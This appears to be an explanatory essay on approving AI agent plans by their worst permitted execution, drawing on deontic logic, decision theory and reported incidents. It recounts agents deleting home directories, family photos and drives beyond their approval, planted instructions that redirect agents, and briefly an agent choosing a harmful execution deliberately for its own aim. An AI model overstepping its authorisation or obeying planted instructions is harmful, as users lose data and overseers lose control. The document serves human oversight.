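# Approving AI agent plans by their worst permitted execution

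## What a reviewer approves and how to judge it

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that acts on someone's behalf by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Before acting, many agents describe what they are about to do, and a person or another program approves, changes or rejects the description. The description is nearly always less specific than the action. For example, an agent can carry out "Delete the unused files" in thousands of ways, a few of them disastrous. A cautious approver might say yes only when the worst thing the approval permits would still be acceptable. It is more common to judge a plan by how the agent will probably carry it out, which can lead to the opposite decision about the same plan.

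The decision to approve a plan matters because there is often no second chance to make it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented incidents in which an AI system failed the people using or encountering it. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A supervisor can't react that quickly, so any human judgement has to come before the agent starts.

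### One plan, many executions

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to reduce a company's storage bill, and the agent proposes to delete unused files. That proposal is a *plan*, a description of what an agent will do that leaves some details open. Here, the open details include whether "unused" means untouched for a month or for five years, whether the agent stays inside one folder or follows links out of it, and whether it checks for a backup first. An *execution* is one specific way of carrying out the plan with every such detail settled, such as deleting these 4,112 files, in this order, with this command.

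The *reviewer* is the person or program that approves, narrows or refuses the plan (here, the engineer). The *executor* is the agent that carries out the plan and decides the details left open.

So the engineer who says yes has not approved any particular deletion. The yes covers a whole set of executions, and the executor will pick one. Each execution that the approval permits is an *admissible execution*, and all of them together are the *admissible set*. (Statisticians use "admissible" for a decision rule that no other rule beats across the board, which is a different thing.)

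Demanding a better description helps the engineer only up to a point. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, give the example of telling an agent to handle one's travel. The instruction sets no spending limit, names no acceptable airports and doesn't say whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. A traveller who added all of that would still have left something out. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint, rule and expectation, which they consider infeasible, and which would also defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences in advance either, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step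 directions.

Even an exact command can have many possible effects, so approving it means approving all of them. Many coding agents show the user the literal command they are about to run. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) acknowledges a limit in its own approval scheme: the system can require approval for an exact shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and still have no way to tell which files the command will delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user sees and approves only an ordinary build command for a software project. During the build, a malicious outside component in the project reads the user's login key and alters the user's shell configuration.

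### Errors below the level of the plan

Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot see an error in a low-level detail. Zhu and Cai consider this a general limit on human oversight. They doubt that showing the reviewer everything would solve it, because an operator who sees every call an agent makes may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

The detail can be as small as one character. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In the shell, a bare tilde means the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead.

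Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an accident that happened while an agent was working on safe deletion. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. The agent tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as a dangerous target, and the script did. While cleaning up after the test, the agent reused a variable name from it and wiped the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data. A reviewer reading "write a cleanup script, test it, remove the test files" would have had no reason to object.

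The developer in TechRadar's *'I broke something'* had sensibly told the agent to copy the files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. But the test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted.

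Wang and colleagues describe two incidents that are even closer to the storage example. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until it had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. In the other, a user wanted to clear a single project's cache, and the agent deleted an entire drive partition.

People report these cases because they went wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often cleanups go wrong. But they do show that a plan that reads as harmless can permit a disastrous execution. The reviewer also can't count on repairing the damage afterwards. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully reverse.

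### Two rules and a payoff table

In the storage bill example, the executor is careful with probability 0.95 and deletes only files that nobody wants. With probability 0.049 it is careless and deletes some files that people need and have to restore. With probability 0.001 it is destructive, and the company loses data it cannot replace. The engineer can approve the broad plan, "delete unused files", or refuse it. The engineer can also narrow it to "archive unused files, delete nothing", which saves less money but keeps every file. The figures are illustrative, in units of whatever the company cares about, with refusal counting as zero.

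| Decision | Careful (0.95) | Careless (0.049) | Destructive (0.001) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad plan: delete unused files | 10 | −20 | −1,000 | 7.52 | −1,000 |
| Narrow plan: archive unused files, delete nothing | 6 | −1 | −1 | 5.65 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *expected-execution rule* scores a plan by the average value of its executions, weighted by how likely each is. The score is the sum of P(x) × V(x) over all the plan's executions, where V(x) is the value of execution x and P(x) is the probability that the executor carries it out. The broad plan scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.049 × 20 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9.5 − 0.98 − 1 = 7.52. The narrow plan scores 0.95 × 6 − 0.049 × 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 5.65, so an engineer who follows this rule approves the broad plan.

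The *worst-case rule* judges a plan by the value of its worst admissible execution, the minimum of V(x) over the admissible set. The probabilities of the executions do not affect this value. The scores are −1,000, −1 and 0, and an engineer who chooses the option with the highest score refuses.

Worst-case choice goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk in 1939 (*Abraham Wald*, International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008). In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he considered it a reasonable solution when the probabilities do not exist or the decision-maker does not know them, and suggested behaving "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk".

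Plenty of engineers would look at this table and archive the files, and neither rule lets them. The worst-case reviewer gives up an expected gain of 5.65 in order to rule out a loss of 1. That is no quirk of the numbers: as long as refusing is an option and counts as zero, any plan that could leave things even slightly worse than before loses to doing nothing. (There are rules between the two extremes, such as approving any plan whose worst execution stays above a set floor, and a floor of −5 would let the archive plan through.)

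The expected-execution rule also, oddly, gives almost the same weight to the irreplaceable loss of company data, which subtracts 1 from the broad plan's score, as to ordinary carelessness, which subtracts 0.98. The result depends heavily on the 0.001 chance of destruction. If a little probability moves from careful to destructive execution, the narrow plan scores higher than the broad one once the chance of destruction passes about 0.0029, or roughly one run in 350. Watching an agent do a few dozen jobs can't show whether its chance of destruction is one in 1,000 or one in 350.

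The −1 for the narrow archive plan is also somewhat doubtful, because it assumes that the executor deletes nothing. Zhong and colleagues include a report of an agent that deleted files when its user had asked it to archive them. Unless something other than the agent's good behaviour blocks deletion, the plan's worst *admissible* execution still scores −1, but the worst possible outcome scores −1,000.

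A rare destructive outcome becomes likely if a plan is run enough times. Zhu and Cai note that if an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and its errors are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. If any non-destructive run of the broad plan counts as a success, p is 0.999. The chance that 1,000 runs include no destructive run is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

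This does not refute the expected-execution rule, whose average already includes the destructive runs. A company that repeats the broad plan 1,000 times gains 7,520 on average, compared with 5,650 for archiving. But it should plan for the disaster as a likely event, and the 7,520 figure assumes that the company can stay in business after a loss of 1,000.

The risk also depends on whether the runs fail independently. Suppose instead that all 1,000 runs use one script, which is either sound or fatally broken. The chance of any disaster falls back to 0.1% and the average stays the same, but if the script is broken, all 1,000 runs end in disaster, for a total loss of a million.

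### Three sources of a bad execution

The table puts every ruinous outcome in one column, but a bad execution can result from chance events in the world, an error by the executor or a deliberate choice by the executor. A reviewer can trust probability estimates for some of these causes more than for others.

Chance is the easiest to handle. An agent might delete a file that nobody has opened in three years, only for an auditor to ask for it the next morning or the backup disk to fail that same week. The agent would still be right to do the same again. Companies keep records of how often disks fail and how often people ask for old files, so an average here is based on real data.

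The cases involving junctions, the tilde and the reused variable name are errors. Zhong and colleagues found that in 130 of their 290 reports, the model took an action that did not match what the user intended. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, understood the task but acted too broadly in 50, and used a tool incorrectly in 27, with some reports counted in more than one category. Jones and colleagues distinguish plain mistakes, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, from misread intentions, where the agent misunderstands the request and works steadily towards the wrong result. For example, an agent asked to set up one restricted account switched on password login for the whole machine. Jones and colleagues expect plain mistakes to become less common as models get more capable, but are less hopeful about misread intentions. Both count as errors for a reviewer because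 the agent isn't trying to cause harm in either case.

Testing can measure error rates, but the results apply only to the model tested and to tasks like those in the test. The model can also change without the reviewer's approval. Tom's Hardware reports that in Guillemot's case, Anthropic's software flagged the deletion script as risky and automatically moved the work to a less capable model before the destructive cleanup.

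An executor may also choose a harmful execution deliberately, because the harm serves some aim. The aim may be the agent's own, a risk that Jones and colleagues treat separately and consider less imminent than misread instructions. It may also be that of an attacker who has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Such planted instructions played a part in 21 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In both cases, the probability of harm depends on what the reviewer permits as well as on the executor, because an executor looking for a way to do damage will use whatever the plan allows.

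An engineer looking at an empty drive may not be able to tell whether the cause was a disk failure, a mistake by the agent, or hostile intent. The 0.001 in the table combines these causes. The company can look up its disk failures and test its agent for mistakes, but it has no comparable record for estimating hostile intent.

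## Which executions an approval permits

Applying the worst-case rule requires knowing which executions are in a plan's admissible set. Suppose the engineer approves "delete unused files", and the agent deletes a payroll archive that nobody has opened for two years. The plan's wording doesn't settle whether the approval covered that deletion. If it did, the plan's worst case includes losing the archive. Otherwise, the worst case is milder and the agent has exceeded its approval.

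Logicians and philosophers were arguing about this long before there were AI agents to supervise, mostly with examples about letters, guns and holidays.

### Some way or every way

Deontic logic studies obligation, prohibition and permission. Its dynamic branch deals with actions and allows one action to have many executions, which makes it a good fit for plans. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every execution of the action α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), looks back on a system he published in 1988, which defines a forbidden action as one that always leads to a violation (a state in which someone has broken the rules). "Permitted" then simply means "not forbidden". Meyer also gives a stricter kind of permission:

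- Forbidden: Fα = [α]Violation
- Weakly permitted: Pα = ¬Fα = ⟨α⟩¬Violation
- Strongly permitted: Pₛα = [α]¬Violation

An action is weakly permitted if some way of doing it avoids a violation, and strongly permitted if every way does. If a violation is an outcome below the reviewer's floor, strong permission is the same as the worst-case test, which requires the plan's worst execution to meet the floor. Weak permission requires only that its best execution meet the floor.

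Under the weak reading, P(α ∪ β) is true whenever Pα or Pβ is true, where α ∪ β means "do α or do β". In Csirmaz's example from *Multi-level permission*, permission to mail a letter therefore implies permission to "mail it or destroy it". Most people hearing that sentence would conclude that destroying the letter was fine. This is the well-known *free choice problem*. Meyer explains that the weak formula describes an imposed choice, where one of the two actions is all right but the agent doesn't get to pick. Under the strong reading, Pₛ(α ∪ β) holds only if both Pₛα and Pₛβ hold, which is what people normally mean by "you may do either".

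Some reviewers give approvals in the weak sense, roughly "yes, as long as you do it properly". The admissible set then contains only proper executions, so its worst case is acceptable by definition, but the executor alone must tell proper executions from harmful ones.

Both notions are useful, and van der Meyden, in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, built a logic that can express both, with legal information systems in mind. Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies* (2004), write them as Perm and FreePerm. Perm(α)φ means that at least one execution of α leads to φ using only permitted steps. FreePerm(α)φ means that every execution of α leading to φ uses only permitted steps. In their example, Alice can get a file by copying it from a disk, which the policy permits, or by downloading it from the network, which the policy forbids. So Perm(download ∪ copy)haveFile is true,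 but FreePerm(download ∪ copy)haveFile is false.

FreePerm covers only executions that reach φ, so "every way of deleting files that lowers the bill is permitted" doesn't cover an execution that wrecks the data without lowering the bill. FreePerm covers every execution only if φ is a statement that is always true.

Van der Meyden's logic judges the steps of an execution, where Meyer's original system looked only at the final state. Van der Meyden had noticed that the original system lets the end justify the means: if opening the door is permitted after one has killed the president, then so is killing the president and opening the door. An agent could likewise copy a customer database to a public server, work on it there, remove the copy and leave everything looking tidy. In van der Meyden's version, one forbidden step makes the whole sequence forbidden. Pucella and Weissman add that permission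 for any single step from school to home doesn't extend to every roundabout journey with the same endpoints. (Their Alice goes by way of the docks, where she gets some disreputable people to buy her beer, and then beats up her brother.)

Csirmaz also replaces the yes-or-no label on each step with a grade of confidence, and gives a sequence the lowest grade among its steps. The weak reading then requires at least one sequence to reach a set grade, while the free-choice reading requires every sequence to reach it.

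### Every action has a terrible version

The strong reading suits a worst-case reviewer, but taken literally it permits almost nothing. In Meyer's system, "fire a gun" stands for every course of events that includes firing a gun, whatever else happens at the same moment. So Pₛα implies Pₛ(α & β) for any β: if every way of firing a gun is permitted, then so is firing it while aiming at the president. Since that isn't permitted, firing a gun can't be strongly permitted. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994), in *Contextual Permission*, observe that one can nearly always find something that must not accompany the permitted action, and suggest murder as an example that works generally.

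The same goes for agents. An agent can email the payroll to a competitor while deleting a temporary file. An engineer who counted that as a way of deleting the file would have to refuse every plan, because an agent could do something harmful and unrelated while carrying out any of them.

Dignum and colleagues start their reply from ordinary speech, where "It is forbidden to open the window" rules out opening it along with anything else, but "It is permitted to open the window" doesn't cover opening the window and turning on the heater. They therefore add an operator, *only*, so that only(α) means doing α and nothing else. Suppose the possible events are firing, aiming at the president and chewing gum. Four combinations include firing, and two of those also include aiming at the president. Only(fire) allows just firing alone, which the strong reading can safely permit.

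The operator is too strict for daily use, as they admit. It rules out the gum example as well as the president example, so a permission would have to list every harmless action that might accompany the permitted one. An agent also can't combine two "only" permissions. If one permits it only to delete a file and the other permits it only to write a log entry, it can't do both at once.

Their second proposal is to attach to the permission a *context*, a set of other events that may accompany the action. A context is *safe* if everything guaranteed about the action alone is still guaranteed when those events accompany it. A safe context for firing a gun can include chewing gum but not aiming at the president. Safety depends on the effects one cares about. Watching television while opening a window is safe for someone concerned about the room's temperature, but might not be for someone concerned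 about the electricity bill.

An action may be permitted only alongside another, even when the other is permitted alone. In their example, a person in a house may close the door, alone or while opening the window, but may not open the window while leaving the door open. Similarly, in the storage case, an agent may make a backup, with or without deleting the original, but may not delete the original without making a backup. Approving two actions together does not in itself approve either one alone, and a reviewer who approves steps one at a time can easily lose track of this.

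This deals with the logical problem, because the strong reading no longer forbids everything. But someone must now supply the context. Dignum and colleagues concede that finding the largest safe context for an action isn't simple, and expect that in practice people will only need to check whether a particular event belongs to that context.

### Who settles the details

Whether one good execution is enough to approve a plan depends on who chooses the execution. Computer scientists call an open choice *angelic* if it will be made in favour of whoever is judging the plan, and *demonic* if it may be made as badly as the plan allows.

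*Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2015) applies the distinction to robots, drawing on work by Marthi, Russell and Wolfe on high-level actions. A robot can refine a high-level action, such as "put the block on the shelf", into many different sequences of small movements. The states of the world in which these refinements end are the reachable states. If the robot will choose the refinement itself, it can accept the plan when at least one reachable state satisfies the goal, because it can choose a refinement that ends there. If somebody else will choose, every reachable state has to satisfy the goal.

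In their example, a robot can place a block from the left or from the right, and its gripper ends up on the side it came from. A simplified description of the action leaves out the side. If the planning program treats the missing detail as demonic, it can't guarantee that the gripper finishes on the left, and it wrongly concludes that no plan will work, even though the robot could approach from the left. They also describe a robot emptying a dishwasher. If its model leaves out the arm's path and then allows for every possible path, the planner has to account for broken dishes all over the kitchen each time the arm moves. The example of the gun and the president has the same problem. Here the angelic reading is the right solution because the robot controls its own arm.

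The engineer doesn't choose which execution the agent carries out. In the storage table, the broad plan is worth 10 if the engineer will pick the execution and −1,000 if someone else may pick any of them. A vaguer plan permits more executions, which can only raise the maximum value and lower the minimum. That helps a planner who will fill in the gaps personally, but it counts against the plan for a worst-case reviewer who won't. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (2016) cites a matching rule from the theory of programming, where one refines a program by removing demonic choices or adding angelic ones.

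A formal proof that a plan works may not cover every way of carrying it out. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) separates the agent's own choices from the environment's reactions. Its main guarantee is that if a high-level plan works whatever the environment does, and the agent can always carry the high-level actions through to completion, then *at least one* low-level refinement of the plan also works whatever the environment does. That is enough for the agent, which can find such a refinement, but a worst-case reviewer needs *every* refinement that the approval permits to work.

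A detail is safe to treat as angelic only if the executor shares the reviewer's aim and can tell which way of settling the detail serves that aim. An agent that is trying to help can fail the second condition, so its choices may still have to be treated as demonic. The agent that followed 614 junctions into the live files was trying to tidy up a copy.

### Judging an act by its best version

Moral philosophers have a related puzzle about a person's own acts, the *problem of act versions*. *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (Portmore 2016) illustrates it with a doctor, Doc, and a patient, Pat, who needs an injection. A proper dose would be best. An improper dose would kill Pat. Not injecting falls in between, because Doc would lose her licence and Pat would suffer for a few days until another doctor treated him. Doc hates Pat and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected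 him, she would give the improper dose. The puzzle is whether Doc is permitted to inject Pat.

She is permitted to give him the proper dose, because that would have the best consequences. She can't give it without injecting him, so she is also permitted to inject him. But if she did inject him, he would die, which is worse than her not injecting him, so she is not permitted to inject him. Each step looks sound, but the conclusions contradict each other.

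Portmore blames *omnism*, the view that every act should be put to the same test, whether it is as general as "inject Pat" or as specific as "inject Pat with this dose". His alternative, *maximalism*, applies the test only to maximal options, which are so specific that no other option entails them, except options equivalent in every way that matters. A more general act is permissible if some permissible maximal option includes it. For example, Doc may inject Pat because she may inject him with the proper dose.

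Maximalism and the worst-case rule both evaluate fully specific acts first, but under maximalism a general act needs only one acceptable version. An engineer who applied that standard to approvals would again be using weak permission, and would approve "delete unused files" because the files can be deleted carefully.

The engineer can't do this under Portmore's own account of what an option is. A standard objection to maximalism uses Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has been asked to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it, which is what would happen if he accepted. Critics say that he shouldn't accept, whereas maximalism seems to imply that he should. Portmore replies that the answer depends on what the professor controls now. If a firm resolution today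 would get the review written, he should accept and make the resolution. If he will put it off later whatever he resolves today, then "accept and write" isn't one of his options, and he should decline. In that case, Portmore says, the professor has no more control over his later self than Portmore has over whether the next Congress will amend the US constitution to ban private guns.

If that is true of one's own later self, it is even more true of another agent. The engineer can't choose "approve the plan, and have the agent delete carefully", because the agent controls how it deletes. A hospital manager who knew what Doc was planning would be in the same position. Doc is permitted to inject Pat because she could give the proper dose, but the manager can't make her give it, and should refuse to approve the injection. So maximalism doesn't carry over from acts to approvals in the form that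 would help a lenient reviewer. Its advice to be specific about one's own choice still applies, and the engineer's most specific choices are things like approving this wording, with these limits, on this machine.

An approver can also tell the agent to be careful, though this may not help much. In another of Portmore's cases, a demon will kill everyone if a golfer tees off and slices the ball, and give everyone a tiny reward if he tees off without slicing. The golfer slices about half his shots whether he tries to or not. He can tee off while trying not to slice, but he can't control whether he succeeds, and Portmore judges that teeing off in this way is too risky to be permissible.

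A safeguard, by contrast, can create a new option. Portmore imagines that the professor has an arrangement with a colleague in which copying the colleague on an acceptance means betting 10,000 dollars that he will do the job. If the bet would get him to write the review, he should accept and copy the colleague. Similarly, a technical block on deletion lets the engineer bring about "archive the files and lose nothing".

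None of this decides between the expected-execution rule and the worst-case rule. Maximalism leaves open what makes a maximal option acceptable, and Portmore calls the tee shot too risky without saying how to measure risk.

### What a permission leaves forbidden

Portmore also considers the opposite view, that permission for a general act extends to every specific version of it. He rejects it at once because a parent who may feed his daughter would then be permitted to feed her shards of glass. People don't understand permission that way, but it is hard to say which versions a permission does cover.

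In *A problem about permission*, Lewis (1975) describes a game in which a master controls a slave by issuing commands and permissions. Each command narrows the set of permitted courses of action to those that obey it. A permission widens the set, but it doesn't add every course of action in which the permitted thing happens. Suppose the slave has orders to carry rocks every day and to leave the master's wine alone, and on Thursday the master tells him that he may take Friday off. The slave still may not take Saturday off or spend Friday drinking the wine, and Lewis remarks that "somehow, that is understood".

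Lewis tried five explanations of what a permission adds and found fault with all of them. One is that it adds as little as possible, but the least possible addition is a single way of spending Friday, and the slave surely has some choice. Another is that it adds whatever most resembles the existing orders, but then a man excused from carrying rocks has to spend his holiday lifting weights. A third is that it adds whatever was least forbidden before, but this doesn't explain how anyone ranks forbidden things. A fourth is to list the orders and strike out any that conflict with the permission. That works if the list has an entry for each day. If it has one entry for mornings and another for afternoons, both conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out frees the slave for the whole week.

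The remaining explanation, that the master's purposes settle what is permitted, is the one most people would give for AI agents. Lewis objects that if the slave knows the purposes, he doesn't need permissions, and if he doesn't know them, he can't work out what he has been permitted to do. The slave would have to know enough about the purposes to fill in the gaps in a permission, but not so much that he could do without it. Lewis found it hard to believe that the game works only in that case. This seems less far-fetched for present agents. An agent can guess that the engineer wants to keep the family photographs and still not know whether "unused" means six months or five years.

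Yablo's *A Problem about Permission and Possibility* offers a rule for the case Lewis could not solve. When someone lifts a ban, an act stays forbidden if there was a reason against it independent of that ban. Taking Saturday off stays forbidden because Saturday's orders would have applied even if the slave had worked on Friday. Suppose an agent has standing orders to delete nothing and to preserve any file that the company's lawyers have asked to keep. If the engineer lifts the first order for unused files, the agent still may not delete an unused file that the lawyers want, even if the engineer doesn't mention it.

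This is probably the best available account of an implied limit, and it settles the payroll archive case if the company already had a rule about keeping pay records. If the company had no such rule, the engineer and the agent's developer could argue about the case indefinitely. Yablo's rule also leaves other cases undecided. Suppose the order is to carry exactly one shovel and keep it clean, and the master then permits the slave not to carry exactly one. Under Yablo's rule, carrying no shovel is neither forbidden nor positively permitted. Lewis thought that in some cases no principle could be clearly correct, however much one knew about the people involved.

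### What an approval in plain language covers

*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phones, distinguishes filling in a detail from adding an operation. Suppose a user asks the agent to put a hotel's address in a calendar entry but doesn't give the address. The agent may look it up in the booking confirmation, because the request left that detail open. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not obey it, because the user never authorised that disclosure. Similarly, "Do what Ella tells you" doesn't authorise a transfer to Ella's account if she asks for one. The same policy also treats some actions as unsafe whatever the user approves, such as sending a sexually harassing message, even if the user dictates the message and names the recipient.

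The distinction works well for planted instructions. It helps less with the storage plan, where the agent deletes files in every case and the problem is which files it deletes, because choosing the payroll archive looks like filling in a detail.

Limits stated by type of consequence have the same problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond them. The study sorted risky actions into spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each of the first three categories contained both required actions and overreach. A blanket rule about deletion would therefore have either blocked a deletion the user needed or allowed one the user hadn't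 asked for.

If the engineer assumes that every approval implicitly excludes whatever would turn out badly, the admissible set contains nothing bad and every plan passes. The rule is then as useless as if it counted murder among the ways of deleting a file, which would make every plan fail. A worst-case review should count an implied limit only if someone could have stated it before the agent started, without knowing the outcome. "Keep what the lawyers asked for" meets this condition, but "don't delete anything we'll miss" doesn't, because no one can tell beforehand what will be missed.

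An agent's access can also extend beyond what its task authorises. Much of the web handles permission through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a bank can only ask whether to let the agent make transfers, and the customer must agree or give up on the task. Agreeing also permits calls that the task never implied. The paper proposes treating the task itself as the authorisation. The agent would get only the authority that faithful execution requires and keep none of it afterwards, and any call outside the task would prompt a question to the user. Zhu and Cai likewise warn against inferring authority from the fact that an operation is technically available. They want software to translate a request into named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time.

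The difference between what an agent can do and what it may do matters in practice. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond the scope of its instructions. The worst-case rule covers only what the agent may do, so the engineer also needs to know the worst that the machine allows. The archive plan's worst permitted execution has a value of −1, but the machine allows one with a value of −1,000.

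Nobody yet has a dependable way to turn a plain-language goal into limits that a machine can enforce, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) ranks this among the hardest problems in the field. In one approach it describes, the system writes out a proposed scope in readable terms, and the user approves, narrows or rejects it. The engineer would see a list of folders and a cut-off date before the agent touched any file, and could check whether the payroll archive was on the list. This review takes time and attention. The scope also has to be simple enough for a non-expert to check and exact enough for software to apply without judgement, and no existing method reliably achieves both.

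## Decision rules based on the worst execution

After working out which executions each storage plan permits and what each execution is worth, the engineer still needs a rule for turning those values into a decision. The engineer would approve the deletion under the expected-execution rule and refuse every plan under the worst-case rule. Several rules lie between these two, and some would lead the engineer to choose archiving.

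### Five rules on one table

Let W(d) be the value of plan d's worst admissible execution and B(d) the value of its best.

*Maximin* is the worst-case rule of choosing the option with the largest W(d), which in the storage case means refusing. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, uses the standard term *security level* for W(d), because the result will be at least that good whatever happens. His example shows that following maximin can mean giving up a chance at far more money. Someone finds four envelopes on the doorstep and may open only one. The second holds either $2 or one of five amounts between $102,349 and $500 million. A person following maximin opens the third, which holds $201 or $202.

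*Robust satisficing* uses a floor, f, the lowest value the reviewer will accept. The engineer approves d if W(d) ≥ f. With a floor of −5, the archive plan passes and the deletion plan fails.

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in one column of the storage table is the best value in that column minus the option's own value. If the executor is careful, deleting is the best option, worth 10, so archiving has a regret of 4 and refusing has a regret of 10. If the executor is destructive, refusing is best, and deleting has a regret of 1,000. The largest regrets are 1,000 for deleting, 4 for archiving and 10 for refusing, so the engineer archives. This comparison assumes that the executor would be equally careful under every plan, which maximin doesn't require.

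The economist Leonid Hurwicz, also in 1951, suggested a weighted average of the best and worst cases:

H(d) = α × B(d) + (1 − α) × W(d)

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the reviewer's optimism. Deleting scores 1,010α − 1,000 and archiving scores 7α − 1. A reviewer with α below 1/7 refuses, one with α above about 0.996 deletes, and anyone in between archives. Under *Hurwicz's rule*, executions between the best and the worst have no effect, so the careless deletion at −20 does not change the score for deleting.

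*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is the average over the worst few percent of cases. For the deletion plan, the worst 5% consists of the destructive execution (0.1%) and the careless one (4.9%):

(0.001 × −1,000 + 0.049 × −20) / 0.05 = −39.6

Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes gives the archive plan a score of −1. This rule is the only one of the five that uses the probabilities. If the average covers 100% of outcomes, the score is the ordinary expected value, and if it covers a small enough share of the worst outcomes, the score equals the worst case.

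| Rule | Delete | Archive | Refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 7.52 | 5.65 | 0 | Delete |
| Maximin (worst case) | −1,000 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Floor of −5 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Approve archiving only |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 4 | 10 | Archive |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | −495 | 2.5 | 0 | Archive |
| Average of the worst 5% | −39.6 | −1 | 0 | Refuse, or archive with a floor of −5 |

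The 5% in the last row is a convention, but changing it can change the decision here. An engineer who picks the option with the highest tail average refuses at 5% but archives at 6%, because the larger tail includes some careful executions. Deleting has the highest tail average only if the tail covers more than about 53% of cases, which is too large a share for "worst" to mean much.

### Choosing a plan or accepting one

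Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule all rank the options and choose the top one, whereas a plan passes or fails a floor regardless of what other plans are available.

The engineer usually has a single plan from the agent to approve or reject, with no listed alternative except refusal. A reviewer who insists on the best worst case will therefore reject any plan that carries some risk of loss. A reviewer who sets a minimum acceptable worst case can approve a risky plan if it meets that minimum.

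In research on planning programs, *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) similarly separates three tasks: assessing how robust a given plan is, finding the most robust plan, and finding any plan above a set threshold. The paper measures robustness as the probability that the plan succeeds, but the distinction applies equally well to worst cases. A reviewer assesses the given plan and compares the result with the threshold, while the agent searches for a good plan.

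According to the same paper, one can find the most robust plan by raising the threshold step by step. Maximin amounts to doing this until only one option is left. In the storage example, a threshold of −1,000 allows every option, a threshold of −5 leaves archiving and refusing, and any threshold above −1 leaves only refusing.

The word *satisficing* comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for a strategy that aims to meet a requirement. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives the example of a regulator who requires the probability of failure to stay below one in a million per year. He argues that many people who talk about maximising are really satisficing. A stockbroker may claim to maximise clients' wealth, but at the end of the year boasts of beating other brokers.

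*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses the obvious question of why one should settle for good enough when one could choose the best. This challenge has some force when the same person makes the plans and picks among them, but less for a reviewer, whose job is to stop unacceptable plans and who may know less than the agent about which acceptable plan is most useful. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) goes much further and proposes robust satisficing as a general standard of rational choice, in place of maximising utility, but an approval policy doesn't depend on that claim.

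A floor alone is too weak because a useless plan, such as archiving a single file, can pass it. If several plans pass, the engineer can compare them by expected value, which in the storage case favors archiving (5.65) over doing nothing (0). This way, the engineer uses probabilities only after the floor has removed the plans whose value depends on a guess about rare disasters.

Any floor above −1,000 and no higher than −1 gives the same verdicts as −5. When every possible harm is either a nuisance or a disaster, with nothing in between, people who disagree about the exact floor can still agree on every plan. Agreement is harder when the possible losses range gradually from nuisance to disaster.

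### When nobody knows how bad it can get

A floor is easy to apply when the reviewer knows W(d), but often the reviewer has only a best guess about what will happen and no idea how wrong it might be. Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed *info-gap theory* for this situation. An info-gap analysis measures how wrong the guess can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, while a maximin analysis measures how bad the worst case is.

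The theory starts from a best estimate, u₀, and a series of sets around it, U(α), that grow with α. Here α measures distance from the estimate and is unrelated to Hurwicz's α. The robustness of plan d is the largest α at which every possibility in U(α) gives a value of at least f.

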